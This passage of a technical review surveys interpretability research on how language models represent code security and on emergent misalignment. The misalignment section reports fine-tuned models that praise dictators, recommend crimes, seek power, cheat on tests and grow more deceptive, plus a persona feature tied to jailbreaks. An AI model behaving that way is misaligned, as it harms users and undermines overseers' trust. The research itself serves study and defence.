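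The weak result for safety has no obvious technical cause. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe. Vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average in the main dataset, but correcting for length hardly changed the AUROC. Averaging the activations over the whole function made more difference, giving an AUROC 0.117 higher than using only the last token's.

The direction that ranks vulnerable functions above their repairs generalizes across kinds of flaws better than one might expect from the probe results. Melo and colleagues calculated it from one family of flaws and tested it on others. On average it ranked 83.9% of the pairs correctly, but only 70% to 75% where injection flaws were involved.

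The direction may not be specific to security either. In every pair, the vulnerable function is the version before a change and the safe one is the version after it, so the direction might partly represent "code that somebody later improved". The researchers acknowledge this and say that separating the two explanations would require pairs from other kinds of change, such as simplifying code. They found too little such data for C, and the closest dataset, for C++, had only 16 examples.

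The Hugging Face user rufimelo published three dictionaries for one of these models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*. Each has 16,384 features and was trained on the same collection of vulnerability fixes. The dictionaries may be good for studying flaws in code, but they are poorly suited to finding features that also respond to ordinary prose, because the training data contains little or none of it.

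*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced how Gemma 2 2B classified 472 samples of C and C++ as vulnerable or safe. The model relied mainly on attention heads that recognise safe patterns, rather than on anything that detects vulnerabilities directly. If this is typical, a missing length check leaves a "safe" feature inactive instead of activating a "flaw" feature, which is another possible reason why detectors of unsafe code are weak.

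Many flaws in code consist of something missing, whereas an English description has to state that it is missing. A model might therefore have a feature that fires on the description but none that fires on the flawed code, even if it handles both correctly. Researchers should also look for features that fire on safe code and on descriptions of safe code.

### Directions that make generated code safer

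Other researchers report more success, although they look for directions by comparing labelled examples instead of training a dictionary. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch et al., 2026) studies six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt shows two versions of a program, labelled A and B, and asks in English which one the model chooses, without mentioning security. The researchers add "A" or "B" as the answer and read the activations at that letter.

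Their security direction is the average activation when the letter stands for the secure version, minus the average when it stands for the insecure one. Both averages cover the same programs, and the researchers varied the order so that each letter was the secure choice about half the time, so the subtraction removes most of what the programs have in common. An English question surrounds the programs, but the contrast between secure and insecure comes entirely from code.

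The researchers calculated separate directions from Python, C++ and Java programs. They also made a direction for correctness by inserting subtle bugs into working programs and repeating the procedure. The table compares some of these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Security in Python and in C++ | Security and correctness in Python |
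|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Code Llama | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The high values in the first column are good evidence that the models represent security similarly across programming languages. The shared prompt format can't explain them, because the correctness direction used the same format and was very different. The second column suggests that "this code is wrong" and "this code is unsafe" are largely separate in general-purpose models and overlap somewhat more in models specialised for code. Part of the separation may come from the datasets. In Llama 3.1, security directions from three different Python datasets had similarities of only 0.58 to 0.75, still far above 0.02.

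The researchers then added the Python direction to the activations while the models completed 91 programming tasks, and measured the share of programs that both worked and passed the security checks. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the share rose from 52.8% to 60.3%, and it fell to 47.3% when they subtracted the direction. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 49.7% to 52.9%, while random directions of the same length gave 49.0%. But subtracting the direction in Llama 3.1 gave 50.6%, no lower than without steering, so the effect there is less convincing. On a second benchmark with five programming languages, adding the same Python direction raised Llama 3.1's share from 13.6% to 16.8%.

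In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) used a separate probe and direction for each of nine types of flaw. They too started from pairs of vulnerable and secure programs, but read the activations at the last token. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B directly whether programs were vulnerable, its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. Probes on its activations reached 68% when the prompt contained only the program, and 79% when it also included a few examples labelled as vulnerable or not vulnerable.

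The labels in these examples are written in English, so the better probes read activations that combine code with a little prose about it. This doesn't show that code and prose share a representation, because the examples might simply focus the model on security or provide patterns of safe and unsafe code.

To steer the model, Yu and colleagues add a correction only when a probe indicates a risk, and weaken the correction as the program gets longer. Without the weakening, the model's score on an ordinary programming test fell from 79.9% to 69.6%. With both measures, the share of secure programs from the 7B model rose from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%, and its programming score improved slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the programming score improved because buggy code is more likely to be vulnerable, which would fit the overlap between security and correctness that Wendlinger and colleagues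 found in code models. The 3B and 14B models gained only about one percentage point.

In the 7B model, reversing the corrections from two of the four calculation methods made the code more secure, when it should have made it less secure. Yu and colleagues think this may be because they reversed the corrections for all nine flaws at once, and these partly cancelled each other out. It could also mean that some of the original improvement had little to do with security.

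Two other studies steer code generation. *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* describes a direction that targets a single type of flaw and makes the small model Phi-1.5 write safer code in several programming languages. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) introduces a method, DuoSteer, and a dataset that contains only model-written code. The paper warns that reversing its safety direction could in principle produce more vulnerable code.

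### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about how well models represent security, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the model has read | Contrast | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahimic and Cheng | A task in English and test cases, but no program | Solved and failed problems | Single SAE features |
| Melo and colleagues (Java) | One finished function | Faulty and repaired functions | Random forest on SAE features |
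| Melo and colleagues (C) | One finished function | Vulnerable and repaired functions | Probe and average difference |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Two versions of a program, a question and an answer | Secure and insecure choice | Average difference |
| Yu and colleagues | One program, usually after labelled examples | Secure and vulnerable programs, one flaw type at a time | Probes and several kinds of direction |

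The most important difference is whether the method compares two versions of the same program. To see how much this can matter, suppose a function's position along the security direction is a baseline $b$, which depends on what the function does, plus a shift $d$ if it contains a flaw. Repairing the function removes $d$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Assume both are normally distributed, the baselines with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the shifts with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$.

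When a researcher compares a vulnerable function with its own repair, the baselines cancel. The chance of ranking the two correctly is

$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. When the two functions are unrelated, the baselines don't cancel, and the chance is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right)$$

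Setting the first to 0.875 and the second to 0.648, the values for C code, gives $\sigma \approx 1.8\,\delta$. So the two results are compatible if ordinary differences between functions are about 1.8 times as large as the average effect of a flaw. This is only an illustration, because the 0.648 comes from a probe and not from the same direction.

The other methods succeed largely because they give the model something to compare a program with. Wendlinger and colleagues show the model both versions of a program, so it can compare them directly. Yu and colleagues look at one type of flaw at a time, which makes the functions more alike, and their labelled examples serve as a reference. Melo and colleagues say that a detector based on their direction would also need a reference, and suggest using the detector in code review, where every proposed change comes with the previous version.

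Steering with a direction that classifies single functions badly can still make generated code safer on average. Adding the direction shifts each program relative to where it would otherwise have been, so differences between programs' starting points don't matter.

SAE features face an additional difficulty because the sparsity penalty tends to remove small contributions, whereas a probe can combine thousands of small differences in the activations. If a flaw shifts the activations only slightly compared with everything else a function does, a dictionary may well have no feature for it. The absence of a good vulnerability feature in a small open model is therefore compatible with the paired results, and it doesn't contradict the findings for Claude 3 Sonnet, a different model with much larger dictionaries.

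### A security direction and a question about an event

Wendlinger and colleagues tried their security direction once on a question unrelated to software. They asked Llama 3.1 what to consider when planning an event in one's home town, and added the direction at three times the usual strength. The model's advice was to choose a safe location that complied with local regulations. When they subtracted the direction instead, the answer covered the venue's capacity, accessibility and amenities.

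If this holds up, a direction calculated from code alone affects prose on an unrelated topic, which would be the third step of breadth. But safety and regulations are common in advice about events, and the researchers don't show an unsteered answer for comparison. A random direction of the same strength would also have been a useful control. The effect was weaker at lower strengths, and at triple strength the direction no longer improved Llama 3.1's code overall. The researchers present the example as interesting and leave a thorough test to future work.

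A test on prose about software would be more informative, and their method would need little change. The prompt could replace the two programs with two English descriptions, such as "it copies a name of any length into sixteen bytes" and "it copies only as much of the name as fits into sixteen bytes". Neither uses a word like "safe" or "vulnerable". The researchers could read the activations at the answer letter as before, calculate a direction from many such pairs, and compare it with the direction from code. A similarity close to the 0.85 between Python and C++ in Llama 3.1 would be strong evidence that the model represents security in the same way in code and prose, while a value near the 0.02 between security and correctness would suggest that it does not.

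## Persona features in models trained on insecure code

The event-planning example suggested that a direction calculated from code can affect prose on an unrelated topic. Training on code can affect such prose much more. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable Python code. Some of the resulting models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational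 material.

Something in the model must connect insecure code with malicious prose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for this connection in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### One dictionary for two versions of a model

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before training as a chat assistant. They then fine-tuned the chat version on insecure code and, separately, on bad advice in eight fields such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote both the bad answers and the correct answers used for comparison.

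The test for misalignment used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers and counted those that showed intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

To find features behind the change, Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on these prompts and applied the same SAE to both. For each feature $i$ they calculated

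$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over all tokens except those of the system message. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice, and numbered the features by rank. Feature #10 therefore had the tenth-largest increase.

A feature's activation can increase without causing misalignment, so they also steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

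### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 had the largest effect of the ten. In ordinary web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) quotes, for example, a German fighter pilot who fondly recalls firing on a crowd and a fan-fiction villain who schemes to force a marriage. In chat logs, the feature fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The researchers therefore call it the "toxic persona" feature.

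Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. Feature #89, for example, fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Many of the ten features stay active over long stretches of text, on tokens with no obvious connection to their labels, so they seem to represent the kind of text or speaker rather than particular words.

When Wang and colleagues added feature #10's direction to the original GPT-4o, 57% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% normally. Feature #89 produced 43%, and the weakest of the ten features produced 6%. Subtracting feature #10's direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

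The increase in feature #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the nine domains. This evidence is slightly weakened because the researchers had picked the feature partly for its increase in nine of those models. But the separation also held for the models trained on subtly bad advice, which the researchers had not used in the ranking.

The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or health advice, whereas misaligned answers appeared only at 75% for code and 25% for health. Activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained on code that cheats on its tests. That model scored 0% on the misalignment prompts but was more deceptive in other evaluations, such as questions that required tools it didn't have.

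A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. Further fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code reduced this to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on 140 examples of correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing it to 0.5%. But after the health advice, feature #10 didn't fully return to its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The tendency to write insecure code therefore seems partly separate from the malicious behaviour elsewhere.

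### Insecure code compared with bad advice

Training on insecure code had a weaker effect than training on bad advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned or faulty answers in four of Wang and colleagues' evaluations. The advice column covers eight models, trained on obviously or subtly bad advice in four fields.

| Evaluation | Original GPT-4o | Trained on insecure code | Trained on bad advice | Steered with #10 | Steered with #89 |
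|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 20 | 56–71 | 57 | 43 |
| Power-seeking | 0 | 33 | 59–79 | 68 | 63 |
| Code vulnerabilities | 8 | 32 | 53–84 | 36 | 83 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 12 | 61–92 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers attribute the weaker effect mainly to how they generated the data. The model trained on code also tends to answer with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned. Its misaligned prose answers are more likely to express a desire for control or violate someone's privacy, whereas those from the other models are more likely to give harmful advice. The model trained on code also had the most distinctive pattern of increases across the ten features.

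The third row shows that the effect spreads from prose to code as well as from code to prose. Models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health and cars wrote vulnerable code far more often than the original model did. They also did so more often than the model trained on insecure code, which is odd and may mean that the evaluation's tasks differ from the training tasks.

Steering GPT-4o with features known from prose also made its code less secure, but this is weaker evidence of a specific link between those features and insecure code. Feature #573, which fires on first-person narrative, raised the rate of insecure code to 32%, nearly as high as the toxic persona feature's 36%. Some of the increase could therefore come from disturbing the model's activations in almost any way. The sarcastic advice feature's 83% is harder to explain this way, and makes sense if insecure code is the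 programming equivalent of bad advice.

### A shared character, not a shared flaw

The known examples that most strongly activate feature #10 are quotations rather than programs. Training on insecure code made this feature more active in the model's prose answers. This link between code and prose differs from the one suggested for feature 1M/570621 in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fires both on vulnerable code and on discussion of vulnerabilities.

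Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give a programmer insecure code without warning. Strengthening the feature for that character therefore helps the model reproduce the insecure code it is trained on, but also makes it more likely to express the character's views on other subjects, such as dictators and crime.

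The educational control fits this explanation. An assistant that writes a vulnerable program because a student asked for one is being helpful, so training on those examples should not lead the model to adopt a malicious character. If the link were a feature for security flaws, insecure code should have had much the same effect whatever its stated purpose.

Human-written code provides further evidence. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public repositories did not strongly activate feature #10. Most programmers presumably didn't write those vulnerabilities on purpose. But the comparison with GPT-4o's own insecure code is imperfect. Models trained on human-written data became incoherent after only five to ten steps, so the researchers had to stop training them much earlier.

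### Activity on the insecure code itself

Feature #10 might still fire on insecure code, even if such code isn't among the examples that activate it most strongly. Wang and colleagues come close to testing this in two appendices.

In one analysis, the researchers repeated the ranking of features with 100 prompts from each training dataset instead of the misalignment prompts. Feature #10 was among the 100 features that increased most. However, they averaged the result over insecure code and eight kinds of bad advice, so the increase might come mostly from the advice. The increase was also caused by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the feature distinguishes insecure code from secure code in the original model.

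In the other, they added feature #10's direction to the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Prediction improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. The change in prediction error identified bad datasets fairly well, with an AUPRC of 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 of them. AUPRC summarises precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Their chart includes the code datasets, but they state the result only for advice.

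If the second result also holds for code, it would show that the toxic persona makes insecure code more likely, not that insecure code activates the feature. One could test the latter directly with existing data, by comparing the feature's strength in GPT-4o before fine-tuning on the insecure and correct answers to each coding request. If the feature fired more on the insecure answers, it would be responding to something in both code and prose, though probably to malice rather than to a vulnerability.

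### Similar features in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates the result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers averaged each fine-tuned model's activations just before its answer, subtracted the original model's average, and looked for features whose directions resembled the difference. They found features for evil personas, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten such features from one layer of each model significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

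One of the ten Qwen features is much closer to a cross-domain feature for security. Claude labelled it a detector of code injection attacks, including both malicious code and discussion of web vulnerabilities. So training on bad medical advice, which is all prose, moved the model's activations towards a feature that reportedly covers both code and prose about security. However, the label is based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which are attacks rather than ordinary programs with a vulnerability. Of the ten features, this one also had the weakest resemblance to the difference in activations.

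Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the more careful replication in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and compared each with a model trained on good advice in the same field, instead of with the original model. This excludes changes that come only from training on that field. They again found stronger features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weaker ones for refusal and the assistant's identity.

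About 20% of the selected features caused misalignment when steered. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. When three of the models were steered with random features from the same pool of strongly changed ones, the best coherent misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. The misalignment therefore isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The size of a feature's increase didn't predict its effect.

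Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on them did. Like the result for human-written code, this suggests that a feature's response to a text isn't enough to predict what training on that text will do.

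### Directions found without a dictionary

Researchers have also found shared directions without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Adding the result to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. A similar method produces "persona vectors" from English descriptions of traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how these vectors can be used to flag individual training examples likely to change a model's character. Applying one to pairs of insecure and secure programs would be another way to look for the missing link to code.

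Nadaf comes closest to comparing code with other domains. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. From the differences in activations, Nadaf computed a subspace spanned by four directions for each of four domains, including code. The overlap between two domains' subspaces averaged 0.513, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. A core common to all four domains captured 89% of the code subspace.

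The overlap shows that the model represents an explicitly described character similarly across code and other domains. But the instructions that describe the speaker are in English in every domain, and attention can carry that information to the answer whatever the answer contains, so the overlap doesn't show that the model would recognise the same character from insecure code alone.

### Rival explanations

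Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why training on a narrow task has broad effects. The "inference" account is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is writing, and updates a representation of the author that it uses everywhere. The "accumulation" account is that training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. Wang and colleagues' persona explanation is close to the inference account.

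Nadaf's own experiments with code only weakly support the inference account. The first training step on insecure code raised the model's preference for misaligned answers more than the first step on identical code presented as educational, but the difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. This reverses the result of the original study. The rates are low, and Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment generally increases with model size, so the model may be too small to show the contrast.

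A third explanation is that fine-tuning mainly erodes earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. If this were the only cause, fine-tuning should add little misalignment to a model without such training. But Wang and colleagues found similarly high misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning does weaken some features, however. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the features that decreased most. The largest decrease was in a feature that fires strongly where the assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that could repair a model this way had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when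 lowered. Fine-tuning therefore seems to both strengthen a malicious persona and weaken the helpful one that normally suppresses it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the model loses its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Answers from models trained on insecure code clustered near the top of the scale, but answers from the original models did not when they were asked to play toxic characters. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply makes the model play a villain. It is weaker evidence against the claim that persona features contribute, because fine-tuning changes several of them at once and a prompt for one character probably doesn't.

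### Reuse of existing features

The evidence favours the view that fine-tuning reuses existing features rather than creating a new malicious one, though part of it is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE before fine-tuning and kept it fixed, so they could find only features that already existed. A new direction created by fine-tuning would have appeared as a mixture of old features or been lost in the reconstruction error.

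The steering result doesn't have this problem, because feature #10 made the original GPT-4o malicious without any further training. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward a version of the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code, without showing it any examples to copy. The model began to mention a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. A reward carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so the training is more likely to have strengthened a character the model could already represent than to have built one from nothing.

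Nadaf tested reuse more directly by removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model fine-tuned without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to behave badly at all, rather than from generalising. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

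Existing features also account for only a small part of the total change in activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ten features in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* had cosine similarities of 0.077 to 0.141 with the average change. Squaring a similarity gives the share of the change's squared length that lies along that feature's direction, so the closest feature accounts for about 2%. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 9%, compared with the 0.3% expected from ten random directions. The rest may include changes in style and format unrelated to misalignment, and perhaps something new.

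When a fine-tuned model reuses an existing feature, something else in the model must change to activate that feature more often. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced part of this change to attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads by how much each moved the activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Fine-tuning thus seems to change how some existing parts of the model work, in similar places for different kinds of bad advice.

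Neither the three models nor those in the two SAE replications were trained on code. The evidence for reuse after training on insecure code therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o. One could test for reuse by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code while holding feature #10 at zero. If the model learned to write insecure code but stayed harmless in prose, the feature would be necessary for the link between learning insecure code and becoming malicious in prose. If the model became malicious anyway, fine-tuning must have caused the change through another mechanism.

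## How much code and prose share at each layer

Even a well-tested cross-domain feature is weak evidence of how much a model's processing of code and prose overlaps, because one feature among millions may be unusual. A broader approach is to compare everything the model computes for a program and for matching prose, layer by layer. Researchers have done this fairly thoroughly between human languages and between programming languages, but much less between code and prose.

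### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model's intermediate layers map different types of data, such as English, Chinese, code and images, into one shared space. Inputs with similar meanings should lie close together in that space, whatever their type. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates information from regions devoted to particular senses.

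A single similarity score between two long vectors is hard to interpret, so they state the hypothesis in relative terms:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_a,\mathbf{h}_b) > \text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_a,\mathbf{h}_u)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_a$ is the model's vector for a text, $\mathbf{h}_b$ is the vector for its equivalent in another data type, and $\mathbf{h}_u$ is the vector for an unrelated text of that other type. For example, the vector for an English sentence should be closer to the vector for its Chinese translation than to the vector for an unrelated Chinese sentence.

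Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English-Chinese translation pairs in four models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two sentences' residual streams at the last token, then subtracted the average for mismatched pairs at the same layer. Translations were more similar than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

The paper did not run this test on code because equivalent passages of Python and English are hard to find. A footnote reports that even a function and its specification often correspond too loosely to have similar representations. This is a negative result for the comparison that matters most here, but it is informal and given without figures. The method may also be partly responsible, since the vector at the last token largely reflects the model's prediction of what comes next, and the text that follows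 a function usually differs from the text that follows a specification.

The closest substitute in the study is a logical notation that looks somewhat like code. For the sentence "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", it lists the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. Sentences were closer to their own notation than to other sentences' notation, but shared words could explain that. Wu and colleagues therefore swapped the names in the notation for 2,233 sentences with two names, so that Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor, which changed the meaning but none of the words. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the swapped version was, except in BLOOM, the weakest model, which did little better than chance. So models can represent a formal expression and an English sentence similarly because of what they mean, at least when the two match almost word for word, as a program and its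 description rarely do.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

For code, Wu and colleagues relied on the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{p}^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The matrix $\mathbf{U}$ contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The distribution $\mathbf{p}^{(\ell)}$ is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word between about layers 17 and 31, and the Chinese word became more probable only at the very end.

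The tests on code used Llama 2 and the 974 Python programs in MBPP. One test covered 6,923 commas inside lists such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. In the middle layers, the English word "and" was more probable after the comma than the token that actually came next. It was also more probable than "or" or "not", but these are weak baselines because "and" is much more common and may have a higher probability everywhere. A better control would compare the probability of "and" at commas in lists with its probability elsewhere in the same programs.

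The other test covered 540 function-call arguments. In the researchers' example, the definition of Python's `range` function names its arguments `start`, `end` and `step`, but a program fills them with expressions such as `0` or `n`. In the early and middle layers, the vector just before an argument was closer to the argument's name than to the expression in the program. The researchers see the name as an English description of the argument's role. But "start" and "end" are also common names in code, so the result may reflect what the model learned from the function's definition rather than from prose.

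### Changing a function call with two words

The logit lens shows that a word is readable from a vector, but not that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues therefore intervened on calls to `range`, where `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` have the same effect. For 159 calls with one argument, they added the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening parenthesis, at layer 17 of Llama 2. As they increased the strength of this addition, up to 67% of the calls changed to the version that begins with 0. They left out Llama 3 because it usually writes that version without the intervention.

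The vector for "start" probably doesn't resemble the vector for "0", so the intervention seems to do more than insert a similar token. However, the model uses the same output vector for the token "start" in both English and Python. The result therefore shows that this direction influences which form of the call the model writes, but not that the direction's meaning comes from prose. The researchers also don't describe a comparison with a random direction of the same size.

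Similar interventions worked in other types of data. Adding the difference between "good" and "bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using the equivalent words in those languages. In arithmetic, the researchers used English number words to make the model write 2 instead of 3 after `4=1+`. At the best intervention strength, the model wrote 2 and then added `+1` to correct the sum in over 90% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the `range` result because the model adjusted the rest of its calculation to the change, as it would if it had written the 2 without intervention.

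### English words and English neurons

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied the logit lens to translation between programming languages. They gave CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B four translated examples and a new snippet to translate. The translations ran in both directions between all 21 pairs of seven languages. At each layer, they checked whether the ten most probable tokens were English words or keywords from any of 22 programming languages.

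Neither kind had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around layer 15, the probabilities of both rose sharply and for a while exceeded that of the correct next token, then fell as the correct token overtook them. In a translation of a loop from Java to Rust, the intermediate tokens included "until" and "interval", which aren't keywords in either language.

English words were the largest group, but the comparison favored them considerably, because an English dictionary is far longer than any list of keywords and keywords such as `if`, `while` and `return` are also English words. Kargaran and colleagues counted these overlapping words separately in part of their analysis, but it is still hard to tell whether a token such as "return" stands for the English word or the programming construct.

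They also looked for neurons specific to one language, using English Wikipedia articles and code in 11 programming languages. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language and scaled these rates to add up to one. The entropy of the scaled rates $p_z$ is

$$H = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

A neuron active in only one of the 12 languages has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in all of them has an entropy of $\log 12 \approx 2.5$. The researchers selected neurons with low entropy, switched off those for one language at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

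Switching off the English neurons made both models worse at English but had little effect on code. In CodeLlama, the method found clearly specific neurons only for English. In Llama 3.1, it found them for most programming languages, but not for Java and C#, which resemble several of the others.

Kargaran and colleagues contrast this with human languages, where it is hard to find English neurons that can be removed without making the model worse at other languages. English therefore seems easier to separate from code than from other human languages, and results on human languages may overestimate how much code and prose share. But most of Wikipedia has nothing to do with software, so some of these neurons may handle subjects that don't come up in code. Prose about programming would be a fairer comparison.

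The method itself is also in doubt. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used it on Llama 3.1 8B and found that removing the supposed Java neurons raised the success rate on Java problems from 49.4% to 51.5%. Removing the Python neurons hurt JavaScript more than Python. They propose instead scoring each neuron by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the model's prediction error is to it. Removing the Python neurons they found this way reduced success on Python from 46.3% to 7.9%, although JavaScript also fell, from 40.9% to 9.2%. They didn't test English, so it is unclear whether Kargaran and colleagues' English neurons have the same problem.

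### Python and Rust in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares Python with Rust in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The comparison doesn't include prose, but it shows how much the location of shared processing can vary.

The study covers 58 Python constructs, such as `for` loops and `import` statements, and 57 Rust constructs. For each one, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use the construct and 50 in which its keyword appears only in a string, a comment or a variable name. Let $A$ be the set of neurons that are active whenever the construct is present, and $B$ the corresponding set for the keyword alone. The fraction of neurons specific to the construct is

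$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

where $A\setminus B$ contains the neurons in $A$ but not in $B$. If 100 neurons are active for real `for` loops and 80 of them are also active for the bare word, the fraction is 0.2.

Constructs with high fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The fractions peaked at layers 17 to 19 out of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 out of 32 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the peak layers were roughly the same for both languages.

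Both models also reused neurons across the two languages. Wilam paired seven constructs that have the same role in Python and Rust. For each pair, Wilam measured overlap as the number of construct-specific neurons common to the Python and Rust sets, divided by the size of the smaller set. The overlap for loops over a collection was 0.525 in DeepSeek and 0.340 in Qwen. For function definitions, which Python marks with `def` and Rust with `fn`, it was only 0.149 and 0.038. On average, the overlap was nearly twice as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen.

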